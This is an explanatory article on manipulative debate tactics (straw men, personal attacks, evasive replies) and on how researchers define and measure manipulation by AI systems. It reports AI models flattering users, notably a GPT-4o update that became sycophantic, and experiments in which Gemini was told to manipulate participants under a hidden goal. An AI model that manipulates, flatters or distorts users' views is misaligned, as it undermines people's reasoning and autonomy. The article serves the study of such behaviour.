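# Manipulative Tactics by AI Systems in Debate: Classification, Evidence and Measurement

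## What makes a move in a debate manipulative?

A move in a debate is manipulative if it pushes someone towards a conclusion without giving them a good reason to accept it. Scholars of rhetoric, logic and the philosophy of influence studied these tactics first. AI researchers now study them too, because chat assistants respond to people's opinions, AI systems argue with volunteers or with each other in experiments, and automated accounts post in online discussions. Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word and writes a reply by doing so repeatedly.

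In an invented example, a user tells a chat model that the city should lower the speed limit on streets beside schools. The model replies that banning cars from the city would ruin shops and leave disabled residents stranded, and that most voters reject such extreme plans. Every sentence of the reply may be true, but the user did not propose banning cars. The reply refutes a distorted version of the user's position as if it were the real one, which logicians call a straw man.

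It is less obvious that the reply is manipulative, since the model may have misread the message. The effect also depends on the user, who may lose only a minute pointing out the switch, or may miss it and drop a sensible idea because of an irrelevant objection. Whether the reply counts as manipulative depends on what manipulation is, and on whether we look for it in the text, in the listener's reasoning or in what the listener does next.

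### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, treat persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, and divide it into rational and manipulative forms. Later experiments have adopted the vocabulary of their paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*.

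Rational persuasion is influence through relevant facts and reasons that the other person can inspect and reject. In the school-street case, the model might cite accident figures from towns that lowered their limits, or evidence that drivers ignore the signs. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good deliberation includes relevant emotional information, so mentioning injured children is not manipulative in itself. But they consider even sound arguments to be disguised manipulation when they are made in technical terms the listener cannot understand.

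Manipulation influences people by bypassing or weakening their reasoning rather than by giving them reasons to weigh. El-Sayed and colleagues set three conditions that an AI output must meet to count as manipulative. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. It must work by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. And it must do so in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. The car-ban reply misrepresents what the user said, but whether it meets the last condition depends on how likely such a reply is to confuse a user.

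The philosophical accounts behind this definition are more demanding in some respects. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom El-Sayed and colleagues quote, hold that a manipulator acts intentionally and covertly, and targets weaknesses in how the other person makes decisions. According to Noggle, manipulation is wrong because it flouts the norms of rational discourse and so fails to respect the person's autonomy. He calls the wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against the act, though other moral considerations can outweigh it.

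Covertness is the most doubtful of these requirements. Klenk has argued that some manipulation happens in the open. In a debate, for example, a personal attack can draw attention away from the argument even when everyone recognises it as an attack. Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes manipulation that bypasses reason, because the person never becomes aware of the influence, from manipulation that counters reason by stirring a feeling that the person is well aware of but that conflicts with their considered judgement.

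Deception means causing false beliefs, and El-Sayed and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation. Plenty of manipulation involves no false belief. For example, a model might make a user feel guilty for inconveniencing delivery drivers without saying anything untrue.

Coercion changes a person's options by openly offering what the literature calls "irresistible incentives", typically a threat. A model that threatened to lock the user's account would leave their opinion of speed limits unchanged but make the consequences of acting on it worse. The distinction is not perfectly clear, since El-Sayed and colleagues also list threats among the manipulative strategies available to a text-based system.

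Of the categories close to manipulation, honest error is the most awkward for anyone studying AI. A person makes an honest error when they misread or misstate something without aiming to gain by it, and they will normally correct it once someone points it out. The philosophers' requirement of intent excludes such errors from manipulation. The 2024 definition of manipulative output has no such requirement and is based on an output's likely effect, so a sincere but persuasive misreading could qualify. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) built on that definition but described manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing a person's capacity to reason. The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a language model, and a transcript will not show whether it applies.

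The way developers train these models makes it harder still. In training on human approval, people rate a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. By OpenAI's own account, this made the model more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree), although its published principles discouraged that behaviour. OpenAI did not intend the flattery, but training had made it a regular feature of the output rather than an occasional mistake. For a model, then, the more useful test is probably whether its misreadings follow a pattern. Honest misreadings should sometimes weaken the user's position and sometimes strengthen it, and they should stop when corrected. If a model's misreadings keep making the user's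 position easier to refute, "honest error" is no longer a good description, whatever one thinks about machine intentions.

### Tactic, mechanism or effect

Researchers and regulators define manipulation in different places along the path from a message to its result.

One approach identifies manipulation from the text of an exchange, without considering motive or result. It relies on tactics, which are types of move that somebody has listed as manipulative and that a reader can recognise in the text. A behavioural taxonomy is a classification of these tactics. Under this approach, the car-ban reply counts as manipulative if a reader can compare it with the user's message and see that the two don't match. This takes little effort, and other readers can check the result. However, it counts innocent misreadings as well as deliberate ones, and it misses any manipulation that takes a form nobody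 has listed.

A definition by mechanism depends instead on whether the influence bypassed the person's reasoning. This comes closest to what the philosophers mean by manipulation and to what most people object to, but nobody can observe the bypassing directly. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice, because ordinary influence mixes the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

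OpenAI's rules for its own models are closest to this approach. Its Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave, and in the October 2025 version OpenAI (2025) committed not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy", or for eroding participation in civic processes. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document had been reorganised around five values. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reported that these red lines had not changed. He also quotes a passage from the revised text, which says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by replacing the person's judgement with its own.

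Neither text names a tactic or makes harm to the user a condition. Manipulation wrongs the person by undermining their control over their own decision, even if the model guessed their interests correctly. This definition is thin, though, because the red line doesn't explain "manipulation", and "targeted or scaled" suggests influence campaigns more than a single manipulative reply. The red line is also an aim; according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document.

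Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats manipulation as a matter of honesty. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi lists "non-manipulative" next to "non-deceptive" among the honesty properties in the company's equivalent document, which fits the view that a speaker can manipulate without deceiving. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a caveat similar to OpenAI's that the model's behaviour might not always match the ideals in the text.

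European law goes furthest towards defining manipulation by its effect. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, but only where they distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Under the 2023 draft, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. They must do so with the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. The adopted Act keeps the threshold of significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues note.

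That chain includes both technique and mechanism, but the law is set apart by also requiring significant harm. The reply about the car ban would almost certainly fall outside the prohibition, even if it fooled the user completely, because giving up an opinion on speed limits is not significant harm. This requirement is a reasonable starting point for a prohibition, since a regulator should not fine companies for bad arguments, but it would make a research definition close to useless. An experimenter cannot ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers to see whether a model is capable of it, and Akbulut and colleagues give this as their main reason for measuring something milder. They add that small harms to individuals may amount to a large one across a society.

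It makes sense to define "manipulative" by the mechanism and to treat tactics and effects as two kinds of evidence for it. Both kinds are fallible, and they can conflict.

### Two harms and two measurements

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between the process harms and outcome harms of persuasion. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, and they hold that all manipulation involves it. Outcome harm is any harm that results from the changed belief or action.

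Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still lead to a bad outcome. For example, an AI system might give someone excellent reasons to eat a healthier diet, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. Conversely, a coach who body-shames a client wrongs them even if they end up fitter.

Developers have practical reasons to monitor the process rather than outcomes. Outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. People also agree more readily that manipulation is objectionable than they agree about which outcomes are bad. And before a model's release, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, its behaviour is the part that a developer can reliably observe. However, an attempt at manipulation may not always be a harm. If the user laughs at the car-ban reply and repeats the original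 point, the model has treated them badly but has not clearly harmed their thinking. "Attempted process harm" might be a more accurate label for much of what researchers count.

Propensity measures how often a model uses listed tactics under given conditions, and is a proxy for process harm. Efficacy measures how much an exchange with the model changes what people believe or do, compared with people who had no such exchange, and is a proxy for outcome harm.

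Propensity and efficacy cannot replace each other as measures. Suppose model A uses a straw man in 30 out of 100 replies and shifts its listeners' agreement by 1 point on a 100-point scale, while model B uses one in 3 out of 100 replies and shifts agreement by 9 points. Model A has the higher propensity, but model B has the higher efficacy. B's 9 points don't show that it manipulates anyone, because good evidence also changes minds. Akbulut and colleagues call their own measure *persuasive* efficacy for this reason, since it includes any change in belief or behaviour, whether from sound or manipulative arguments. They also found that the frequency of manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed.

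### Where the evidence comes from

The simplest setting is a chat in which a user asks for help or offers an opinion and the model has no side to defend. Researchers can collect the replies and look for manipulative tactics, which shows how often the model uses them but not whether they work. A straw man has a weakness here that flattery and evasion don't, because the user reading the distorted version of their position knows what they actually said.

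In other studies, an AI system argues with a person for a position the researchers assigned. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine of these studies on questions of public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds, while a control group flipped information cards. Afterwards, everyone gave a final view and chose whether to act on it, including with money. The researchers gave the model the same sort of hidden goal in two versions of the conversation. In one, they told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they left the methods open but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

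Two features of this design affect how well the results generalize. The control cards were slanted towards one side, so efficacy here means the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided reading. Even the milder instruction gave the model a covert goal, which an ordinary chat assistant would not normally have, so the tactics that appeared under it were only partly spontaneous, though more so than tactics the researchers told the model to use.

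An AI account arguing in an online forum is in the same setting, but with an audience. If it distorts its opponent's view, the opponent may be unmoved, but silent readers who have not followed the thread closely may mistake the distorted version for the real one.

In the last setting, two AI debaters argue before a judge. Each debater is a model that researchers assign to a side and ask, or train, to win. The target of persuasion is now the judge rather than the opponent, so a straw man succeeds if the judge believes it, and the judge may know the opponent's position only from the debate. But the opponent has a strong reason to object immediately, which a tired or trusting chat user may not do.

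The judge may be a human or an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to label or score another model's output. The concept of autonomy is harder to apply to an LLM judge. A debater can get such a judge to return the wrong verdict by means unrelated to the merits, but it is doubtful whether this wrongs the judge in Noggle's sense, and the practical harm falls on whoever relies on the verdict. Researchers also use LLM judges to mark the tactics in finished transcripts. An LLM judge that is fooled by a straw man when deciding a debate may well overlook the same straw man when marking tactics, and the count of tactics will then be too low.

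## How are straw men, personal attacks and evasive replies told apart?

Straw men, personal attacks and evasive replies can be told apart by what the reply contains in place of a relevant answer. A straw man replaces the other person's claim with a different one. A personal attack, or *ad hominem* ("to the person"), doesn't change the claim but argues from something about the person who made it. An evasive reply doesn't answer the point at issue, whatever it discusses instead. Logicians usually classify both straw men and personal attacks as fallacies of relevance, because both bring up something beside the point, so that category doesn't help a reader decide between the two labels. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that the taxonomy of fallacies is in dispute.

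One invented exchange can show straw men, personal attacks and evasive replies. At a public meeting, A says, "The centre should be closed to cars on Saturdays." She gives two reasons: traffic pollutes the air on the busiest shopping day, and shop sales rose when a nearby town tried the same thing. B, who opposes the plan, speaks next.

### Straw men: distortion, selection and invention

Suppose B replies, "If we shut cars out all week, half the shops will be gone by Christmas." B is arguing against a seven-day ban, when A proposed only one day. We can spot the distortion by comparing B's version of the claim with A's own words and asking whether A would accept it as hers.

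Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, describe the straw man as having a function, refuting the opponent's position, and a form, misrepresenting that position. A straw man needs both. If B misstates A's proposal while asking how deliveries would work, he has made a mistake, but he isn't trying to refute her. If he attacks the misstated proposal, he makes two errors, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* identifies in a similar case. A doesn't hold the view he attacks, and even if she did, its falsity would not make her actual claim false. For example, an all-week ban could ruin the shops even if a Saturday closure helped them.

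*Fallacies (1)*, a chapter from a 2002 textbook by Frans van Eemeren, Rob Grootendorst and Francisca Snoeck Henkemans, describes the usual techniques: quoting the opponent out of context, leaving out restrictions (here, "on Saturdays"), and exaggerating by turning "some" into "all". That last change makes the claim easier to refute. If A had said that some shops would gain, her claim could still be true even if B named ten that lost money. But if B gets the audience to hear "all shops would gain", he needs only one.

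Most textbooks treated distortion as the only form of straw man until Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin published *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006). Their second form is selection, in which the speaker picks a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents the opposition in general, or the overall state of the debate. B might say, "One of these car-free people wrote online that exhaust fumes make you bald. That's what we are being asked to vote for." The post may be real and B may quote it exactly, so checking the quotation will reveal nothing wrong. We have to check whether B knew of a better argument for the same position, which he did because A had just given him two, and whether he treated defeating the bad argument as defeating them all.

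*Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) calls this form the weak man and distinguishes it from the hollow man, in which the speaker invents both a silly position and some vague person who holds it. B's version would be "Some people say that nobody should be allowed to own a car, and this town won't stand for it." The obvious response is to ask who said so. Aikin and Casey treat "some say" as the typical giveaway, because a speaker who names nobody is harder to accuse of lying. The 2002 textbook describes a subtler variant, in which the speaker firmly declares the opposite of a view that nobody has expressed. For example, "I, for one, want our shops to survive" suggests that A does not.

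Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, hold that readers can detect a misrepresentation only if they know what the correct representation would be. The three forms require very different knowledge. Detecting distortion requires only A's own words, which a transcript contains. Detecting selection requires knowing the wider debate well enough to say which arguments are good. Detecting invention requires being fairly sure that no such opponent exists, which is difficult because somebody on the internet usually holds even a very implausible view. Anyone who works only from transcripts will therefore catch distortion far more reliably than selection or invention.

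Restating someone's position is also a normal part of arguing, and every restatement leaves something out. If B says "So you want the cars gone at weekends, but the bakery gets its flour on Saturday mornings", he has wrongly added Sunday, but his objection still applies to what A proposed. Readers can test a restatement by restoring the original wording and seeing whether the objection still works. If it does, the restatement was a fair simplification or, at worst, a harmless slip.

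Aikin and Casey go further and argue that these moves become fallacies when the speaker uses them to close the argument prematurely and make the opponent look incompetent, and that misrepresentation is not what makes them fallacious. A music teacher who tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat is distorting the truth to make her listen. Someone who disposes of a terrible argument first, without pretending that it is the other side's best, may be clearing the way for a better discussion. Logic textbooks are full of invented arguments that few sensible people would make, and in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), Brian Ribeiro asked whether ordinary philosophy teaching commits the selection form.

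This account explains the classroom cases well, but it seems too lenient elsewhere. B could misstate A's plan politely, invite her to respond, and still leave half the audience believing that she wants to ban cars all week. The account is also hard to apply to a single reply, because the reader has to judge what B was trying to achieve.

*Don't Feed The Trolls* also describes the reverse of a straw man, the iron man, in which someone makes an argument stronger than it was. This is often generous, but it can misrepresent a third person. For example, when a television interviewer pointed out that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes, the politician Eric Cantor denied it. A blogger then defended Cantor by replacing his denial with the more defensible claim that Reagan had cut taxes overall, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty. Her criticism was correct, and it looked wrong only because the blogger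 had changed the claim she was criticising.

### Personal attacks, and when a person's character matters

An ad hominem argument uses something about a person as the reason to reject what they say. An insult alone doesn't qualify. "Don't be a fool, their sales rose because they opened a new car park that month" is rude, but it answers A's argument. Even a polite remark such as "A has sold bicycles for twenty years" may be an ad hominem, if B uses it as a reason to reject A's argument. A reader can test B's reply by striking out everything B said about A. If no reason against the closure remains, B's only argument was about A.

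Both the Stanford Encyclopedia and the 2002 textbook recognise three versions:

- **Abusive:** "A is a crank, and I won't waste the meeting's time on her plan." B cites a bad quality of A's.
- **Circumstantial:** "A sells bicycles. Of course she wants the cars gone." B cites A's interests or motives.
- **Tu quoque ("you too"):** "A drove here tonight." B cites a conflict between A's words and her conduct.

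Poisoning the well is an attack made in advance. If B says "Remember that the cycling club will say anything to get its way" before A has given her reasons, he gives the audience grounds to discount them. The content of the attack can overlap with any of the other versions, so it has to be identified by its timing.

Studies define these labels differently, so two studies could report the same number of circumstantial attacks but have counted different things. *Before Name-calling* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018), in its survey of earlier work, uses "circumstantial" for accusations of hypocrisy and "tu quoque" for the "he did it first" defence. It puts hidden agendas under a separate heading, bias, and adds guilt by association. Under that scheme, "A drove here tonight" is circumstantial, but the remark about bicycles is not.

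None of these versions is always a fallacy. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton analysed them using argumentation schemes, or common patterns of everyday reasoning. Each scheme comes with critical questions, and the strength of the argument depends on the answers. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, state the basic ad hominem scheme as "X is a bad person, therefore X's argument should not be accepted". Its critical questions are whether the premise is true and whether the person's character is relevant to the particular claim. Walton also asked whether the attack justifies rejecting the argument outright or only giving it less weight.

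Suppose the remark that A sells bicycles is true. Her second reason was that sales rose in the nearby town. If that town has published the figures, anyone can look them up, and A's job has no bearing on them. But if she also says, "I counted the cars last Saturday and there were more than ever," the audience is relying on her word. The textbook makes an exception for this situation because a witness's reliability bears directly on the testimony.

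Even then, the attack should usually lower the audience's confidence rather than destroy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes work by Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who measure the strength of an argument with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Some invented numbers show what this means for A's count. Say the audience starts out thinking it 50% likely that traffic was unusually heavy. If it was heavy, any observer would report so 95% of the time. If it wasn't, a neutral observer would wrongly report heavy traffic 10% of the time, and a bicycle seller 60% of the time. The probability that traffic really was heavy, given the report, is then

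$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.10}\approx 90\% \text{ for the neutral observer,} \qquad \frac{0.95}{0.95+0.60}\approx 61\% \text{ for A.}$$

(The 50% starting point cancels out.) Pointing out A's interest was fair and made a large difference, but her report is still some evidence, so B would go too far if he told the meeting to ignore it.

Gajewska and colleagues use a cruder model, in which the acceptability of an argument is its logical status multiplied by the speaker's credibility, which is either 1 or 0. A successful attack sets credibility to 0, which makes even a good argument unacceptable. This would be a terrible way for an audience to judge arguments, but it has some merit as a description of election debates, since voters are choosing a person whom they will have to trust with decisions nobody has debated yet. Gajewska and colleagues examined 97 exchanges from United States presidential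 debates in which one candidate attacked the other's character and the other replied. The accused candidates argued against the content of the accusation 59% of the time, attacked the accuser's character in return 32% of the time, and disputed whether the accusation supported the conclusion the remaining 9% of the time.

Pointing out an inconsistency can be fair too. The textbook counts it as a fallacy only when the opponent's other statement or action lies outside the discussion. If A argues for Saturdays only and later insists that Sundays were always part of the plan, B should point out the change, because the audience can't assess a plan that keeps changing. But B would commit the fallacy by objecting that A drove to the meeting, because her driving doesn't affect whether the plan is good.

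### How personal attacks arise in a debate forum

Most textbook examples are invented, as are the ones above. Habernal and colleagues studied real attacks in Change My View, a Reddit forum where a user posts an opinion, invites others to argue against it, and can award a "delta" to a comment that succeeds. With Reddit's cooperation, the researchers obtained the whole forum, about 2 million posts, including deleted ones. They counted a comment as an ad hominem if moderators had deleted it for being rude or hostile.

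This is a looser standard than the one used so far, because a rude comment may still contain a good argument. To check the labels, the researchers had crowd workers judge 452 comments, and the workers agreed with the moderators on 87.8% of them. This is good evidence that people recognise the same comments as attacks, though it doesn't establish that each attack replaced an argument.

Only 3,866 posts, or 0.2%, were attacks, whereas an earlier study found incivility in 19.5% of comments under online news articles. The gap is not surprising, because incivility is a broader category and Change My View users have agreed to strict rules. Only 15% of attacks drew another attack in reply.

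In threads with a single attack, the attack was the last comment 48.6% of the time. It is doubtful that most of these attackers had run out of arguments, although Habernal and colleagues connect the finding with the popular belief that people turn to insults when they do. In their data, about 66% of the attackers had not taken part in the thread before, and only 11% wrote even one ordinary argument in it. The moderators' deletions may also have ended some of these threads.

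The researchers then looked for what triggers attacks. They asked crowd workers to rate 1,800 opening posts on three-point scales. Half of the posts had drawn attacks but no delta, and the other half had drawn a delta but no attacks. The posts that drew attacks were rated slightly more controversial (1.23 on average, against 1.06). Ratings of how reasonable the posts were differed even less.

A second analysis used the three comments that came before either an attack or a delta in exchanges between two people. A neural network predicted which of the two would follow with about 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then read the words to which the network had given most weight. Before attacks, they found swearing, direct orders, sarcasm, complaints about missing evidence, reinterpretations of the other user's position and accusations of fallacies. In one thread, a user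 complained of a straw man, saying that the other had assumed what he believed and then attacked the assumption. A distortion, or an accusation of one, may therefore lead to a personal attack. But the researchers compiled this list by hand from the network's weights, and an argument that is already heated could produce both the accusations and the insults.

Habernal and colleagues found the textbook subtypes of ad hominem hard to apply. They gave 200 attacks to 16 workers each and asked them to choose among five subtypes. The workers classed 41% of the attacks as abusive but often disagreed about the rest. Long attacks mixed several subtypes, and some attacks fitted none. In a further 400 attacks, workers marked the exact passage or passages that made each comment an attack. Vulgar insults made up 31.3% of these passages. Another 13% mocked the other person's ability to read or understand,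 a category the researchers had not found in studies of ad hominem. They concluded that a comment should be able to carry several labels. The subtypes' confusing names may also have made the workers' task harder.

### Evasive replies

Suppose A now asks B, "Would you vote for a trial this summer, and for how many Saturdays?" B replies, "What I care about is a thriving town centre." To test for evasion, we write down what would answer the question (here, a yes or no and a number) and look for it in the reply. If A asked no question, a reply is evasive when it addresses neither her claim nor her reasons. This is harder to judge, because nobody is obliged to respond to every point in a speech.

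The best-known typologies of evasive replies come from research on political interviews. In *How Not to Answer Questions in Political Interviews*, Peter Bull and Kate Mayer (1993) studied television interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock from the 1987 British election campaign. They sorted 30 ways of not replying into 11 categories. These are ignoring the question, acknowledging it without answering, questioning it, attacking it, attacking the interviewer, declining to answer, making a political point, answering incompletely, repeating an earlier answer, claiming to have answered already, and apologising. An attack on the interviewer can also be an ad hominem, so a single reply may fit both labels.

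*"I Never Said That"* (Thomas and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler taxonomy for a dataset of interviews with United States presidents. It became the basis of a 2026 shared task at SemEval, a regular competition in which research teams test their systems on the same language problem. The taxonomy's upper level sorts replies into three classes by how clearly they give the requested information, and its lower level has nine categories. The replies below are invented answers to A's question.

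| Clarity | Category | B's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Yes, for six Saturdays." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "I've put six car-free Saturdays in my diary for July and August." |
| Ambivalent | General | "I'm open to sensible experiments." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "Yes, I'd vote for one." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "A trial is one idea, but it's the buses that need fixing." |
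| Ambivalent | Dodging | "We have the best market in the county." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I won't say before the council has met." |
| Clear non-reply | Claiming ignorance | "I don't know yet." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean the whole centre or only the High Street?" |

These categories measure clarity, not honesty. The implicit reply leaves little doubt about what B thinks. In the three clear non-replies, B openly gives no answer, so A knows that she must ask again or wait. The risk of manipulation is greatest with general, deflecting and dodging replies, because a listener may wrongly believe that B has answered. Counting every reply except the explicit ones as evasion would greatly overstate the amount of manipulation.

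Some questions don't deserve a direct answer. If A asks, "Why are you so keen to go on poisoning our children?", B cannot give a reason without accepting that he is poisoning them. Logicians call this a complex or loaded question, or the fallacy of many questions. The 2002 textbook blames the person who asks it, for treating something as agreed when it isn't, and recommends splitting the question in two. A could ask whether Saturday traffic harms children, and then, if B agrees that it does, why he supports it. If B replies, "I don't accept that I'm poisoning anyone", he has declined the question and still addressed the point at issue. Bull and Mayer's typology has a category for attacks on the question, so a literal-minded coder might mark this as a non-reply, but it would be wrong to call it evasive. (The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some scholars don't think a loaded question is a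 fallacy either, since asking a question is not making an argument.)

According to the textbook, speakers also don't have to defend a position again if they have already defended it successfully against the same person and nothing has changed since. In that case, "I've answered that" is a fair reply.

### Five close relatives

Writers on manipulation often list other tactics next to these, and the boundaries can be confusing.

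A red herring is a new topic that draws attention away from the old one. For example, "The real scandal is what the council spent on the town hall" changes the subject without misstating A's plan or saying anything about A. A red herring is one form of evasion, but a vague reply can also be evasive if it stays on topic without answering.

Whataboutism means answering a criticism by pointing to some other wrong, as in "What about the lorries on the ring road? Nobody complains about those." It resembles a tu quoque, except that the other wrong need not be A's. It can be a fair argument if it bears on A's reasons. If she wants the closure because of air pollution and the air is worse on the ring road, B may reasonably ask why she is starting with the centre.

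In a Gish gallop, named after the American creationist Duane Gish, the speaker makes so many weak points so quickly that the opponent cannot answer them all. B might raise parking, ambulances, weddings, hailstorms and the price of paint in one minute. Every point may address A's actual plan without attacking her character. The fault is the number of points, so a reader who labels one sentence at a time will miss it.

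Moving the goalposts means raising the standard of proof after the opponent has met it. For example, B asks for evidence from another town, A supplies it, and B then says that only a town with the same population would count. Recognising this requires reading at least two of B's turns. B may have a good reason for the change, such as learning that the town A chose is a ski resort and therefore a poor comparison.

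The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the motte-and-bailey after a medieval castle in which people lived in an exposed courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. Suppose B claims that the closure will destroy every shop in town. When A challenges him, he says he only meant that some shopkeepers are worried, but once A stops challenging him, he repeats his original claim. B uses a straw man to make A's position easier to attack, whereas he uses a motte-and-bailey to make his own easier to defend. If he gave up the strong claim for good, he would be making a concession.

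### Why the same words can be fair or foul

The textbook comes from pragma-dialectics, a school that van Eemeren and Grootendorst founded. In this school's view, the purpose of an argument between two people is to resolve a difference of opinion. The ideal version, called a critical discussion, has four stages, in which the parties establish what they disagree about, agree on starting points and rules, exchange arguments and doubts, and then decide where the original disagreement stands. Ten rules govern the process, and a fallacy is a move that breaks one of them and so hinders a resolution.

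Each of the main tactics breaks a different rule. A straw man breaks the rule that an attack must relate to the position the other party has advanced. Refusing to defend one's own claim breaks the rule on the burden of proof. Personal attacks, like threats, break the rule that nobody may prevent others from putting forward views or doubts. The textbook places personal attacks under this rule because someone who convinces an audience not to listen to a speaker has in effect shut that speaker out of the discussion.

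Since the rules concern the obligations each party has taken on, the same reply can follow a rule in one exchange and break it in another. If A claims that sales will rise and B says "Prove it," B is making a demand that any critic may make. But if B claims that the closure will ruin the shops, A asks for evidence, and B replies "Prove that it won't," B is avoiding the defence of his own claim by making A argue for the opposite.

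Threats work in a similar way. Say B speaks for the traders' association and warns that the association will stop paying for the Christmas lights if the closure goes ahead. The threat gives the council a reason to act differently in a negotiation over what the town should do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people don't normally treat such threats in labour disputes as fallacies. But the threat is irrelevant as a reply to the claim that sales would rise.

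Like a behavioural taxonomy, the account does not depend on motive. Under it, people sometimes break the rules unintentionally, and this still counts as a violation.

Other theorists judge an argument by how well it supports its conclusion rather than by rules of discussion. Harvey Siegel and John Biro hold that arguments exist to take us from what we know to what we don't yet know, and that a fallacy fails to do this. On their view, "A drove here tonight" is a bad argument because it gives no reason to doubt the plan, whatever the parties have agreed. Hahn and Oaksford object that procedural accounts ignore how strongly the evidence supports the claim, which they use probabilities to measure.

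They are right that a list of rules gives little guidance on degrees of strength, and the calculation about A's traffic count shows why degrees matter. But an evasive reply may contain no argument, so a theory of bad arguments can't be applied to it, while under a theory of discussion B at least owed A an answer. Anyone studying all three tactics together therefore has good reason to start with the rules, then assess the strength of any reasons a reply gives.

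However, the reader needs context, and much more of it for some tactics than for others. Habernal and colleagues showed two groups of crowd workers 100 comments without context, and the groups agreed closely on which were personal attacks (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A reader can usually recognise an insult on its own, but has to know that A said Saturdays to see that "If we shut cars out all week, half the shops will be gone by Christmas" is a straw man.

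## Which lists of manipulative tactics have been drawn up for AI systems?

Most researchers who list manipulative tactics for AI systems have taken their items from the psychology of influence, studies of slanted news, earlier AI safety experiments, or text that models wrote, rather than from the fallacies in logic textbooks. Straw men, personal attacks and evasive replies therefore appear in some lists but not others, and two teams using different lists could read the same transcript and report very different amounts of manipulation.

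### Lists that start from the listener

El-Sayed and colleagues made their list to help developers find and reduce the sources of harmful persuasion in text-based systems. They reviewed the literature and held workshops with academics from fields such as philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics. They kept only items that existing research clearly linked to persuasion. This gave them six mechanisms, which they divided into 37 model features. They also ranked the mechanisms by risk of process harm.

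| Mechanism | Features | Examples | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | 4 | Posing as a human, fake expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | 7 | Gaslighting, scapegoating, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | 9 | Saying "I", simulating feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | 6 | Politeness, flattery, sycophancy | Intermediate |
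| Alteration of choice environment | 5 | Anchoring, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | 6 | Remembering the user, adapting to their views | Lower |

Many of these features are harmless in themselves. A polite assistant that remembers its user's name would show several of them without manipulating anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues put personalisation at the bottom because choosing the good reasons that matter most to a particular person doesn't damage that person's reasoning, although it can make other techniques more effective. Nobody could count all 37 features in a transcript. Five, including gaze and touch, apply only to systems with a body or an avatar, and others are abilities rather than actions, such as being able to produce a believable answer in any context.

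The group called "manipulative strategies" is the closest to a list of tactics. Its seven items are pressure to conform, stirring up negative emotions such as fear or guilt, gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality), othering (setting "us" against "them"), scapegoating, threats, and unsupported promises of reward. Each describes a kind of pressure on the listener rather than a fault in an argument. El-Sayed and colleagues say their list is only a starting point and suggest that developers could use it to instruct a language model to detect manipulation in another model's output.

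Google DeepMind later drew eight manipulative cues, or signs of manipulation in what a model writes, from this work for the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues. The researchers used the cues both to instruct the model and to measure its propensity to manipulate. When a tactic is missing from such a list, the researchers neither ask the model to use it nor look for it. None of the eight cues covers straw men or evasion. The closest to an ad hominem is "othering and maligning", but othering assigns bad qualities to a group of outsiders rather than to the person who made the argument.

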